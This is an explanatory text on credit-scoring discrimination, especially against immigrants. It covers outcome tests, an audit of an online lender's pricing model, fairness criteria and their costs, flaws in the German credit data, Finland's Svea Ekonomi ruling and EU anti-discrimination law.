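A lender can pass an outcome test and still treat groups unequally. If examiners accurately used nationality to predict profit, marginal immigrants and natives would be equally profitable and the test would find nothing, although the law forbids the practice. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found this kind of discrimination alongside bias among New York judges and concluded that outcome tests cannot rule out every violation of American anti-discrimination law. The British result for women therefore does not prove that the lender treated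 women and men alike.

### Whether the loans help the borrowers

Profit in this study is the money customers paid in minus the money they received, so it also measures what the loans cost them. Marginal immigrants who got loans, including those who defaulted, paid an average of £767 more than they received. A rule that ranks applicants by long-run profit favours people who will keep borrowing at about 600% interest.

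Such a loan may still be worth having. Of the applicants, 27% said they needed the money for an emergency and 5% said they wanted to avoid overdraft charges. Being refused could have cost some of these applicants more than the interest. Another 23% wanted the money for shopping or a holiday. Applicants this lender refused may also have gone to another lender that charged as much.

Defaulting can also hurt the borrower. About 43% of marginal immigrants defaulted on their first loan. If the lender reports this to a credit bureau, a newcomer's British credit file may begin with a default, and a single bad entry has a large effect when the file has few others. The loan would then make it harder to borrow later from a bank at a much lower rate.

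Dobbie and colleagues write that the effects of high-cost credit on borrowers' welfare are largely unknown, and that their data cannot determine them. A fair comparison would require following marginal applicants after the decision and measuring their debts, missed bills and later access to credit. The same rotation of examiners would make that possible, because some marginal immigrants received loans by chance while others very like them were refused.

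## Finding and correcting a biased model: an online lender's loans and experiments on other lending data

The examiners at the British lender could refuse applicants but could not set interest rates. Many online lenders use a model for both decisions, so an error in the model also affects the interest that approved borrowers pay. In December 2025 Coots and colleagues published an audit of one such American lender. Its model seems to have underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, who therefore paid too little interest for their risk, and overestimated the risk of women, who paid too much. The audit did not cover immigrants, but the same test would work for them. Other researchers have measured what it costs to correct such errors.

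### Equal returns as a test of prices

The lender's software approved and priced every loan without human involvement. Coots and colleagues had the repayment records of 79,251 three-year personal loans that the lender made in 2019. Their test extends Becker's outcome test from refusals to prices. A lender that matches each borrower's rate to their risk should earn about the same return from every group. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has overcharged that group.

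They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the rate *r* that solves

*P* = *C*₁ / (1 + *r*) + *C*₂ / (1 + *r*)² + …

Here *P* is the amount lent and each *C* is the money received in a later period. They added up the payments of everyone in a group, solved for *r* to get one return for the group's whole portfolio, and expressed that return as an annual rate.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 at 15% to 100 people in each of two groups. Five people in the first group pay back nothing, so the lender receives 95 × $1,150 = $109,250 and earns 9.25%. Eight people in the second group pay back nothing, so the lender earns only 5.8%. It would have to charge the second group 18.75% to earn 9.25% there too. The groups would then differ in their default rates and interest rates, but unlike a difference in returns, these differences would not be evidence of bias.

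Average profits were misleading in the British study because examiners made a yes-or-no decision about customers who were worth very different amounts. Averages are more informative when a loan's price is supposed to rise with the borrower's risk so that every loan has the same expected return. This assumes that lenders compete and don't demand extra profit for taking risks.

The platform had no record of applicants' race or gender, so it estimated both. It estimated race with a standard method that combines surname and neighbourhood, and gender from first names. Someone with a 70% chance of being Black counted as 0.7 of a person in the Black group and 0.3 across the other groups. This mixes the groups slightly, so the true differences between them are probably larger than the measured ones. Assigning each person to their most likely group gave similar results.

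### Who paid too little and who paid too much

| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

A difference of one percentage point is worth about $10,000 a year on every $1 million that borrowers owe.

The lender's target returns don't explain the gaps. It wanted extra profit for taking risks, so it set higher targets for loans on which it expected to lose a larger share of the money. Lower returns from Black borrowers and men would have been deliberate if these groups had been safer than others, but they were among the riskiest. The lender's targets for them were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent them, so correct prices would have made their loans slightly more profitable than other people's.

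Borrowers also choose among offers, so if men and Black applicants were better at turning down expensive loans, the ones they accepted would be cheap for their risk. Coots and colleagues used a second set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to predict the returns the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and they found the same gaps.

That left the model to test. The lender would not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the lender's variables, leaving out race and gender. They compared predicted and actual default rates within each group. The rates matched closely for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but Black borrowers defaulted noticeably more often than the model predicted. The predictions were accurate for men, but women defaulted slightly less often than predicted.

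The lender's real model might not have made the same errors as this reconstruction. Coots and colleagues therefore also compared borrowers whom the lender had charged the same interest rate, presumably because it judged their risk to be similar. Black borrowers again defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men.

A model can be clearly wrong about one group and almost right about all the others, because if it gets the overall default rate right, its errors must balance out. If it underestimates the risk of a tenth of borrowers by five percentage points, it overestimates everyone else's by only about half a point on average, which is hard to see on a chart.

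### A correction that the law forbids

The researchers' remedy was to give the model the estimated race and gender of each borrower. Its predictions then matched actual default rates in every group. They estimated what this would have done to the lender's decisions:

| Group | Change in approval rate, in percentage points | Change in interest rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 | +0.8 |
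| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 | little change |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | little change |

Coots and colleagues expect this to remove the gaps in returns, but they do not estimate the lender's total profit. The price change of 0.8 points is plausible because it is close to the shortfall on loans to Black borrowers. The lender would earn more on those loans but make fewer of them, and it would lend to some women it had been refusing. Whether its profit would rise also depends on how many people would turn down the higher rates. The model was trained on loans made in 2019 and repaid during the pandemic, so its estimates for other years are less certain.

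American law forbids correcting the bias by adding race or gender to the model, because that is disparate treatment. As the law stood in December 2025, leaving the model unchanged could also be illegal. Women paid more than their risk explained, which might support a claim of disparate impact, and courts had refused to accept "market forces" as an excuse for such gaps. A lender could look for permitted variables that explain the difference between men and women, but a variable that was merely a proxy for gender would raise the same legal problem.

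The legal conflict would be similar for immigrants, although the lender's model probably overestimates their risk, whereas it underestimates the risk of Black borrowers. The credit scores that the Federal Reserve Board studied had errors in the same directions. If this model does overestimate immigrants' risk, they are in the same position as the women in the audit, and loans to them should earn more than average.

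The audit doesn't test whether the model is biased against immigrants. Hispanic and Asian borrowers include many immigrants, and their loans earned about as much as those of white borrowers. But within these groups, the model could overestimate the risk of recent arrivals and underestimate that of people born in the country, and the two errors would cancel. A surname doesn't show whether a borrower arrived last year or comes from a family that has been in the country for generations. A lender that records when its customers arrived could run the test, since it requires only each borrower's group and payments.

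An audit of the loans a lender made would still miss immigrants who were refused. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse some minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly, and pass such an audit. This gap matters most where newcomers' main problem is refusal.

### What "fair" means in a formula

Researchers who correct models usually aim for something other than equal returns. They choose a fairness criterion, a condition on how the model's decisions relate to group membership, and change the model until it comes close to meeting it. Kozodoi and colleagues (2021) compare three such criteria. In what follows, P(accept | A) is the share of group A that the lender accepts, and B is the other group.

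**Independence** requires equal acceptance rates:

P(accept | A) = P(accept | B)

**Separation** requires equal acceptance rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would default:

P(accept | would repay, A) = P(accept | would repay, B)

P(accept | would default, A) = P(accept | would default, B)

**Sufficiency** requires that accepted people repay equally often:

P(repay | accepted, A) = P(repay | accepted, B)

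A stricter form of sufficiency applies at every score, not only to accepted applicants as a whole, and is close to calibration by group.

The criteria conflict even for a lender that makes no mistakes. In the invented example, 600 of the 1,000 newcomers have a 5% risk of default and 400 have a 25% risk. Suppose there are also 1,000 natives, 900 with a 5% risk and 100 with a 25% risk. The lender knows everyone's risk and accepts only the safer people, on whom it expects to earn $65 each.

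| | Newcomers | Natives |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 60% | 90% |
| Share accepted among those who would repay | 66% | 92% |
| Share accepted among those who would default | 23% | 64% |
| Share of accepted people who repay | 95% | 95% |

The lender meets sufficiency but fails the other two criteria. To equalize acceptance rates, it could accept 300 riskier newcomers, which would reduce its $97,500 profit by $22,500 (23%), or refuse 300 safer natives, which would reduce it by $19,500 (20%).

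A lender that starts with the faulty model, which gave every newcomer a risk of 16%, accepts no newcomers and 90% of natives. Correcting the model narrows the gap in acceptance rates from 90 percentage points to 30 and raises profit by $39,000. Profit falls only when the lender closes the remaining 30 points. The cost of fairness therefore depends on how much of the gap comes from error and how much from real differences in risk.

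Kozodoi and colleagues prefer separation because independence can lead a lender to make loans to people who will default, which harms them as well as the lender, while sufficiency allows a lender to turn away far more good payers in one group than in another. This is a reasonable argument about the interests of applicants, but as the table shows, a lender can violate separation without misjudging anyone.

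Hurlin and colleagues discuss another criterion, which requires equal acceptance rates among people with similar incomes, jobs and credit histories. It can hurt the group it is meant to protect. In their example, women have fewer serious accidents than men with the same driving record, so charging both the same for car insurance overcharges women. Similarly, if immigrants repay better than natives with identical files, a lender that accepts both at the same rate rejects too many immigrants.

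Many auditors use a simpler test. They divide one group's approval rate by the other's and treat a result below 0.8 as a warning. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this "80 percent rule" to American credit law, but Hurlin and colleagues note that it comes from hiring guidelines that the federal employment regulator adopted in 1978. In the example the ratio is 60 / 90 = 0.67, so the lender that judged everyone correctly would fail the test.

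### How to correct a model

A modeller can intervene at three stages: in the training data, during training, or after it.

**Reweighting** changes the training data. Each past borrower gets the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

so that repayment no longer goes with membership of a group. Suppose that 90% of all borrowers repaid and 20% belong to group A. If the two were unrelated, 18% of borrowers would be members of A who repaid. If only 12% are, each of them gets a weight of 0.18 / 0.12 = 1.5. The model then learns from data in which A looks as reliable as everyone else, whether or not it is.

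**Constraining the model** changes what it tries to achieve during training. The training procedure minimises

prediction error + *η* × *D*

where *D* measures how much the predictions reveal about group membership and *η* sets how much that matters. With *η* at zero the model cares only about accuracy. Another version trains a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and rewards the first for defeating it.

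**Separate cut-offs** change the lending decision without changing the model. The lender accepts members of group A who score above *τ*ₐ and members of group B who score above *τ*ᵦ, choosing the two values to satisfy a criterion. In a variant, it reverses decisions only for people whose predicted outcome is uncertain, accepting those in the disadvantaged group and refusing those in the other. The lender can also recalibrate each group's scores separately, which is the nearest equivalent to the correction in the American audit.

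Reweighting and constraints need applicants' group only during training. Separate cut-offs use it in every decision, so they are the most open to a charge of disparate treatment, but they are easy to install because they don't require a new model.

Hurlin and colleagues propose another repair that needs no retraining. They look for a single variable that makes the model fail a fairness test, then give every applicant the same value for it. In their tests on gender, changing one variable could be enough to pass, and the model stayed more accurate than with methods that re-estimated it. For immigrants, the obvious candidate is length of credit history, but neutralizing it may reduce accuracy. When the Federal Reserve Board deleted it in an experiment, recent immigrants' scores rose but the model sorted everyone less accurately.

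### The measured cost on seven data sets

Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight corrections for bias on seven sets of loan records, ranging from 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. The records came from Germany, Taiwan, Britain, the Benelux countries and several data-mining competitions. The protected group was people under 25, who made up 2% to 20% of each set. The study predates 2025 and does not examine immigrants, but few others measure how much profit fairness costs lenders.

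The table compares each correction with a model built only for profit. A positive number in the last column means the gap in separation narrowed.

| Correction | Change in profit | Improvement in separation |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training data | −23% | 61% |
| Transforming variables to hide the group | −11% | 5% |
| Penalty for revealing the group | −4% | 9% |
| Second model that guesses the group | −14% | 3% |
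| Direct constraint on a fairness measure | −7% | −21% |
| Reversing uncertain decisions | −31% | 75% |
| Cut-offs that equalise error rates | −60% | −11% |
| Recalibrating each group | −27% | −108% |

Every correction lost money, and three of the eight also widened the gap in separation. The penalty method lost the least, but Kozodoi and colleagues chose its *η* to maximise profit, so the penalty was probably mild. That would also explain why it achieved so little.

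They also looked at the best results from any method on each data set. Bringing the gap below 0.2 cost 4.9% of profit on average, or no more than one cent for each euro lent. Removing it completely cost more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level quite cheaply. This conclusion is somewhat generous, because a gap of 0.2 could mean that a lender accepts 90% of good payers in one group and 70% in the other. They also picked the best results after seeing how each method performed on the test data, which no lender can do when it chooses a method.

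To measure profit, they assume that a good loan earns 26.64% and that a default costs 27.5% of the loan on average, so in cash terms the lender breaks even at a default risk of 49%. As printed, the formula adds 26.64 cents per euro for each good payer the lender accepts and subtracts 26.64 cents per euro for each one it refuses. This counts a missed good customer twice, so any correction that refuses good payers looks more expensive than it would be in the lender's accounts. The percentages are better for ranking the methods than for forecasting income.

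The measure of separation can miss the errors that noisy scores cause in a group with thin files. It adds the difference between groups in acceptance rates among good payers to the difference among defaulters, then takes half the absolute value of the sum. Suppose a lender accepts 90% of good payers and 20% of defaulters in one group, but 80% and 30% in the other. The lender makes more errors of both kinds in the second group, as it would with noisier scores, but the two differences cancel and the measured gap is zero. The formula also makes separation resemble independence, which may partly explain why the two had a correlation of 0.95 in the results.

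The poor result for recalibration seems to contradict the American audit, in which calibrating by group worked. The most likely explanation is sample size. The audit used tens of thousands of loans, whereas in the smallest of the seven data sets, each correction was fitted to records that included only about 23 people under 25, too few to estimate a default rate, let alone a curve. A bank with a few dozen immigrant borrowers would have the same problem and might do better to leave its scores unadjusted.

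### A 2026 test without profit figures

The July 2026 preprint *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* reports much cheaper corrections. It uses 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. The study defines the disadvantaged group, 22.8% of applicants, by a combination of postcode and surname origin. This group may include many immigrants and their children, but the study does not identify either.

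| Model and correction | AUC before | AUC after | Approval ratio before | Approval ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reweighting | 0.734 | 0.723 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Decision trees, second model that guesses the group | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Neural network, reversing uncertain decisions | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The more accurate models had wider gaps in approval. Each correction brought the ratio above 0.8 and lowered the AUC by less than 0.02. The preprint contains no profit figures, and a small fall in AUC does not guarantee a small fall in profit, because the AUC covers every possible cut-off and a lender uses only one.

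The reported numbers give stronger reasons for doubt. The logistic regression supposedly approves 11.4% of the disadvantaged group and 17.1% of the others, while correctly approving 52.8% and 69.3% of those who would repay. About 85% of the population repays, so a model that approves that many good payers must accept more than half of all applicants. The preprint also cites a Brier score of 0.162 as evidence that the model is well calibrated. This score is the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better, and predicting a 15.2% risk for every applicant would have scored 0.129. Finally, according to the text, the model did not use group membership, but the published list of its weights includes one for the group.

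Some of these may be labelling or reporting errors. Until the author explains them, the preprint is weak evidence that fairness costs little, and a lender should not base its plans on it.

### The German credit data and its "foreign worker" column

One of the seven data sets in the 2021 comparison has a column for foreign workers. It holds 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Hofmann (1994) released the data publicly as *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, and it became a standard test for new methods. According to *Representation Fidelity* (2026), which builds on this data set, it is the third most used in research on fair algorithms, with 35 uses in one survey.

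That survey, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), reports that the code for foreign workers in the popular release is reversed, so anyone who follows the documentation will believe that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German, when in fact fewer than 5% were foreign. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced this and other mistakes in 2019, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository published a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019).

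The reversal does not affect a model's accuracy, because an algorithm works equally well whichever of two groups is labeled 1, but it changes the meaning of any claim about the column. A paper reporting that foreign workers defaulted more often than Germans would have found the opposite. A paper that tried to protect foreign workers from a biased model would have treated the Germans, about 95% of the sample, as the minority.

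Even with the right codes, the column supports few conclusions. Fewer than 50 of the borrowers were foreign workers. If 30% of them defaulted, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so most differences from the Germans would be indistinguishable from chance. A bank had approved all of them in the 1970s, and the data leave out the applicants it rejected. The compilers also deliberately oversampled bad loans, which make up 300 of the 1,000, so the default rates do not describe the bank's real customers.

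The errors have done more damage to research on sex bias, which many fairness papers study using the same data. One column combines sex with marital status and gives women who are or have been married the same code as unmarried men, so no one can recover a borrower's sex from it. The survey describes experiments that supposedly do so as "noisy at best", and found researchers still using the column years after the correction.

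Because of this problem, *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* uses the corrected version of the data. *Representation Fidelity* argues that the data's age and surplus of bad loans matter less for its purpose, checking whether the recorded facts about applicants match how they describe themselves. The 2021 comparison of corrections used the older release but defined its protected group by age, which the reversed code does not affect. A lender looking for evidence about immigrants should disregard results that rely on the foreign-worker column in either version.

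### Counting the people a lender refused

Experiments like these usually measure profit only on past loans because of selective labels. This can make a correction look worse than it is, because its main benefit may be to bring in good customers whom the old model refused, and those people are missing from the test.

Suppose a correction loses the lender $2,000 on the people in its records but leads it to accept 100 newcomers it used to refuse. If all 100 come from the safer group, they bring in $6,500 and the lender gains $4,500 overall. If the lender picks the 100 at random, 60 will be safer and 40 riskier, and they bring in $900, which does not cover the loss. The lender breaks even when about 68 of the 100 are safer, so it has to choose slightly better than chance, which might be possible with a model that has some useful information about newcomers.

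Reporting profit as an average per loan can also hide a gain. Suppose the lender in the example has 900 safe native borrowers and starts lending to all 1,000 newcomers. Its total profit rises from $58,500 to $67,500, but its average profit falls from $65 a loan to about $36, so a manager who watches returns on approved loans would see a failure. The average leaves out refused applicants, including those who would have been good customers.

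Taking refused applicants into account does not always strengthen the case for the correction. When Monedo approved applicants in Spain at random, they fell seriously behind on repayments far more often than its usual customers there, so a lender that relaxes its standards for everyone may well lose money. The case for relaxing standards is stronger for a group that the lender has held to a stricter standard, as the British lender did with immigrants.

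The records of past borrowers can also make a correction look less costly than it is. If a bank accepted only newcomers with excellent jobs, a test on its records will suggest that relaxing the cut-off for newcomers costs nothing, though later applicants may have worse jobs.

A lender can test whether the corrected model is more profitable by using it for a random half of applicants and the old model for the rest, then comparing total profit per applicant, counting each refused applicant as zero. This costs less than lending to applicants at random, because the lender takes on added risk only with people on whom the two models disagree. It also measures both the customers gained and the loans that went bad.

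## Scoring by language and place of residence: a Finnish ruling and European law

On 21 March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ordered the lender Svea Ekonomi to stop basing credit decisions on a score calculated from applicants' sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. The lender had refused credit to a man with no missed payments on record because people who shared those traits had worse payment records on average. He was a native Finnish speaker, so the case is not direct evidence about immigrants. But a lender that has no information about a newcomer's past repayment has the same reason to judge by the group, and mother tongue and address often indicate foreign origin.

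### Points for belonging to a group

In July 2015 the man, who was in his thirties and lived in a sparsely populated part of Finland, tried to buy building materials online on credit. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, Svea Ekonomi first told him that it did not have to explain its refusal. It then said that it had used a statistical rating, which might differ considerably from an individual's actual circumstances. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to the tribunal.

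Svea Ekonomi had checked its own records, the Finnish register of payment defaults and the applicant's score, but had not asked about his income. The records and the register held nothing against him. However, the register listed only failures to pay, so someone who had repaid ten loans looked the same in it as someone who had never borrowed. In that respect his file was as uninformative as a newcomer's, and the decision depended on the score.

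The scoring system awarded points to each group according to the share of its members who had a poor credit history. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than speakers of Swedish, the country's other national language. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

The real points are not public, but an invented scorecard shows how this can happen. Each applicant starts with 100 points, loses one for every 1% of people in their group who have a default on record, and needs 62 to pass.

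| Points lost for | The applicant | A woman, otherwise the same | A Swedish speaker, otherwise the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Mother tongue | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Age | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Place of residence | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Score** | **60, refused** | **63, accepted** | **64, accepted** |

Adding up group averages in this way is statistically poor and legally doubtful. If Finnish speakers have more defaults partly because of where they live, the applicant loses points for the same fact twice, once under language and once under residence. A logistic regression avoids this by estimating all the weights together.

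The score also left out the man's clean record, which the lender could see in the register. It was based instead on how common bad records were in the groups he belonged to. Suppose that 1,000 people share his four traits. A hundred have a default on record, and 40 of these will default again. Of the other 900, only 27 will default. The average risk is 6.7%, but the risk for someone with a clean record is 3%.

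Suppose that the lender gains €25 on a €500 purchase if the customer pays and loses €475 if not, so that it breaks even at a 5% risk of nonpayment. A lender that uses the group average refuses all 1,000 applicants. A lender that uses individual records accepts the 900 people with clean ones and expects to earn €10 from each (0.97 × €25 − 0.03 × €475), or €9,000. Nobody has published what Svea Ekonomi lost by refusing the real applicant, and nobody can know whether he would have paid, but he looked like a sound customer on the facts that the lender held.

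### Why the tribunal rejected the statistical defence

Finnish law allows a business to treat people differently if the treatment rests on legislation, has an acceptable aim and uses proportionate means. Svea Ekonomi relied on this exception. The tribunal accepted the aim, since lending is a business run for profit and the law requires lenders to check creditworthiness, but it rejected the means. It held that assessing creditworthiness means looking at the person's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets, and that a lender may not decide solely on a model of how other people behaved.

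The tribunal objected to the use of place of residence because the lender had offered no evidence that average figures for an area showed whether a particular resident could repay. It objected more strongly to mother tongue, because scoring by language in practice sorts people by ethnicity, which also put ethnic minorities with other first languages at a disadvantage. According to FIN-FSA (2020), the Finnish financial supervisor, the tribunal held that the ban on using sex has no exceptions. Age could be acceptable, mainly for young people, who have had little time to build up a credit history.

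In making an allowance for age, the tribunal came close to accepting that a lender may use a group trait when the applicant has no record of their own. Newcomers lack such a record at any age, but the tribunal made no similar allowance for language or residence.

The tribunal's distinction between individual and group information makes sense because income bears directly on whether someone can meet the payments, while mother tongue bears on it only through other things, which the lender could have asked about. The distinction is not a statistical one, since every forecast uses the behaviour of other people, and income predicts repayment only because earlier borrowers with that income did or didn't repay. The word "solely" also matters, because FIN-FSA reads Finnish law as generally allowing statistical methods as a supplement to verified information about the customer's finances.

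According to AlgorithmWatch, the tribunal went further on residence, finding that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods. That is too strong as a general claim, since Cookson and colleagues' comparison within postcodes showed that American credit scores vary with where people live. The lender's failure to produce evidence is a better ground for the decision.

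### What Finnish lenders did next

The tribunal gave Svea Ekonomi six months to comply and set a fine of €100,000 if it did not. In a statement published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Ombudsman called this the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending and added that other creditors seemed to use similar scores. The lender's country manager defended it by telling MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, that such scoring was very common and that no outside body could set the criteria for a lender's decisions. The company said it would appeal but did not, so the decision is final. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman separately ordered the company to change how it processed applicants' data and to explain the logic of its scoring to the man who had complained, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea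 Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

After the ruling, the lender still had a practical difficulty, because all its credit was for purchases in online shops, where it is hard to investigate a customer's finances at length. In the invented example, a €15 manual check would cost more than the €10 profit on a sound customer. A ban on group scores therefore leads to more good loans only if the lender can get individual information cheaply.

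Finland has since made this easier with its Positive Credit Register, which shows a person's income and existing loans as well as failures to pay. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman (2021) welcomed the plan, hoping it would reduce the use of discriminatory criteria in scoring. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) found that all the unsecured consumer lenders the supervisor reviewed in 2025 used the register and used its income data appropriately. This helps immigrants because a newcomer with a job in Finland can show several months' wages long before she has repaid enough loans for a lender to judge her by them. The register would normally still lack what she earned and repaid abroad.

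The same review found that some lenders had never checked whether their scoring criteria complied with equality legislation. This was seven years after the ruling and five years after the supervisor had reminded every bank of it. The review relied on the lenders' own answers, so the true number may be higher.

Scores of this kind can also lead a lender to accept people who cannot afford the loan. Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, examined loans of 80,000 to 400,000 kronor that Svea Ekonomi made in Sweden in the summer of 2019, some of them under a product aimed at people with payment defaults on record. According to the judgment of Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2024), the administrative court of appeal, the company's score models gave great weight to factors such as type of housing, age and marital status. The judgment also contains the argument that predicting whether someone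 will probably repay is different from establishing that they have the means to. Someone may repay by going without necessities, which a default-risk model records as a success. Requiring lenders to check applicants' means tends to help newcomers with good jobs, who can prove their income at once but not ten years of local repayments.

### The reach of European law

The Finnish tribunal could rule on language because the Non-Discrimination Act lists it, along with nationality, origin and "other personal characteristics". European Union law is narrower in some respects, and its protections are spread over several laws that cover different things. It uses the term "direct discrimination" for disparate treatment and "indirect discrimination" for disparate impact.

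| EU law | Nationality | Place of residence | Language | Thin file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial Equality Directive (2000) | Excluded | Covered if it stands in for an ethnic group | Covered if it stands in for an ethnic group | Covered only if it puts a particular ethnic group at a disadvantage |
| General Data Protection Regulation, on automated decisions | No ban, but a right to an explanation | No ban, but a right to an explanation | No ban, but a right to an explanation | No ban, but a right to an explanation |
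| Consumer Credit Directive (2023) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| AI Act (2024) | Checks for bias that other EU law forbids | Checks for bias that other EU law forbids | Checks for bias that other EU law forbids | Training data must represent the people scored |

### Country of birth is not ethnic origin

The Racial Equality Directive forbids discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in the supply of services, including credit, but expressly leaves out nationality (European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights and European Court of Human Rights, *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, 2018). The EU treaties ban discrimination by nationality, but this protects citizens of member states. A Filipino nurse in Denmark therefore has to show that a lender treated her worse because of her ethnic origin.

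*Jyske Finans* (2017), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied with his partner for a car loan. The lender asked him for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, but did not ask his Danish-born partner for any. He won before the Danish equality board, and the lender challenged the decision in court.

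The Court found no direct discrimination. According to training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law, this was because a state may contain more than one ethnic group, so country of birth is not inextricably linked to ethnic origin. The Court also found no indirect discrimination, as *The definition of discrimination* notes. Indirect discrimination would have required the rule to put a particular ethnic group at a disadvantage. The lender's rule applied equally to Bosnians, Americans and Somalis, and "people born elsewhere" are not an ethnic group.

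Under this reasoning, the directive does almost nothing about the main problem with credit scores. A model that lowers scores for a short local credit history does so whatever country the applicant came from, and the more evenly it harms immigrants from different countries, the weaker their claim under the directive. Even a lender that accepted foreign credit records from India but not from Nigeria would be sorting by country, and a Nigerian applicant would still have to connect the country with an ethnic group.

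Scoring by postcode can be easier to challenge. The ERA slides also cover an earlier case about a Bulgarian electricity company's practice in districts where most residents were Roma. To defend itself, the company would have had to show that the practice was in no way based on the districts being mostly Roma. A lender that marks down a district with one large minority could face the same demand. MTV Uutiset reported a similar warning from Finland's Ombudsman about Svea Ekonomi, that scoring by residence could allow indirect discrimination by ethnic origin.

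The Court returned to the definition of ethnic origin on 18 December 2025, in a case about Danish housing law. The law required changes in areas where more than half the residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", and some tenants lost their leases. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) repeated that nationality or country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, which depends on several factors. But it also held that the Danish law might discriminate by ethnic origin, depending on circumstances that the national court has to assess, according to Agence Europe's *Public housing in Denmark*. A lender that grouped applicants as "non-Western" would therefore face more legal risk than one that asked for a place of birth. The handbook also describes an employer who said publicly that he could not hire "immigrants", which the Court treated as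 direct discrimination. A lender that says it will not lend to immigrants can therefore break the law, while one that says it lends only to citizens might not.

National law can fill this gap by protecting citizenship, as Finland's does. Few equality bodies seem to have ruled on refusals of credit to foreign nationals, but Lithuania's Equal Opportunities Ombudsperson (2026) decided such a complaint on 21 April 2026. The bank argued that it applied clear and objective criteria of creditworthiness and risk to all customers, whatever their nationality or citizenship. This defence addresses only direct discrimination, because a requirement such as a permanent right of residence could still be indirect discrimination even when applied to everyone.

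### The right to an explanation

An applicant who suspects discrimination first has to find out how the lender reached its decision. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Lenders and credit bureaus could each avoid this rule by saying the other was responsible. The bureau only calculated the score, and the lender that made the decision did not know how the bureau had calculated it.

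The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit bureau involved. It held that a bureau that produces a score is itself making an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score. According to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), this was the Court's first interpretation of the rule. The Court did not ban scoring. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, it left the German court to establish whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception allowed it, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national law or based on the person's explicit consent.

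The safeguards that go with some of these exceptions may help newcomers more than the restriction does. Applicants can ask for human review, give their own view and contest the result. A reviewer can read a foreign bank statement that the model has no field for. If a lender's software refuses a newcomer because the bureau has no score for them, the automated decision would be the lender's rather than the bureau's.

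In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court set out what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

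An explanation of that kind would have shown immediately that the Finnish applicant would have got the credit with a different sex or mother tongue. It would be less useful to an immigrant with little local credit history. A lender could clearly and honestly tell her, "We would have accepted you with four more years of local history," but she would have no ground for complaint unless another law forbids the lender to count history in that way.

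### The Consumer Credit Directive

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive comes closest to such a law. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. Finland's new rules took effect that day, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. The directive's Article 6 prohibits conditions for getting credit that discriminate against consumers legally resident in the Union on the basis of nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include language, ethnic origin, birth, sex and age.

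This goes well beyond the Racial Equality Directive in its treatment of nationality. A lender that accepts only citizens now has to justify the policy, even if the people it refuses belong to many ethnic groups. The mention of residence plainly covers someone who lives in one member state and borrows in another. The wording is broad enough to cover scoring by district within one country, as in the Finnish case, but it is less certain that it does.

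Article 6 allows different conditions where "objective criteria" duly justify them, and much will depend on how courts read this. A lender that refuses a five-year loan to someone whose residence permit expires in two years can argue that the permit affects whether it will get its money back. The applicant can reply that most such permits are renewed and that the lender has no figures showing otherwise. The Finnish tribunal's approach to place of residence, which put the burden of evidence on the lender, would favour the applicant. The article does not mention credit history, so a newcomer refused for having too little of it would have to argue that the requirement falls mainly on foreigners and that the lender has a better way to judge them.

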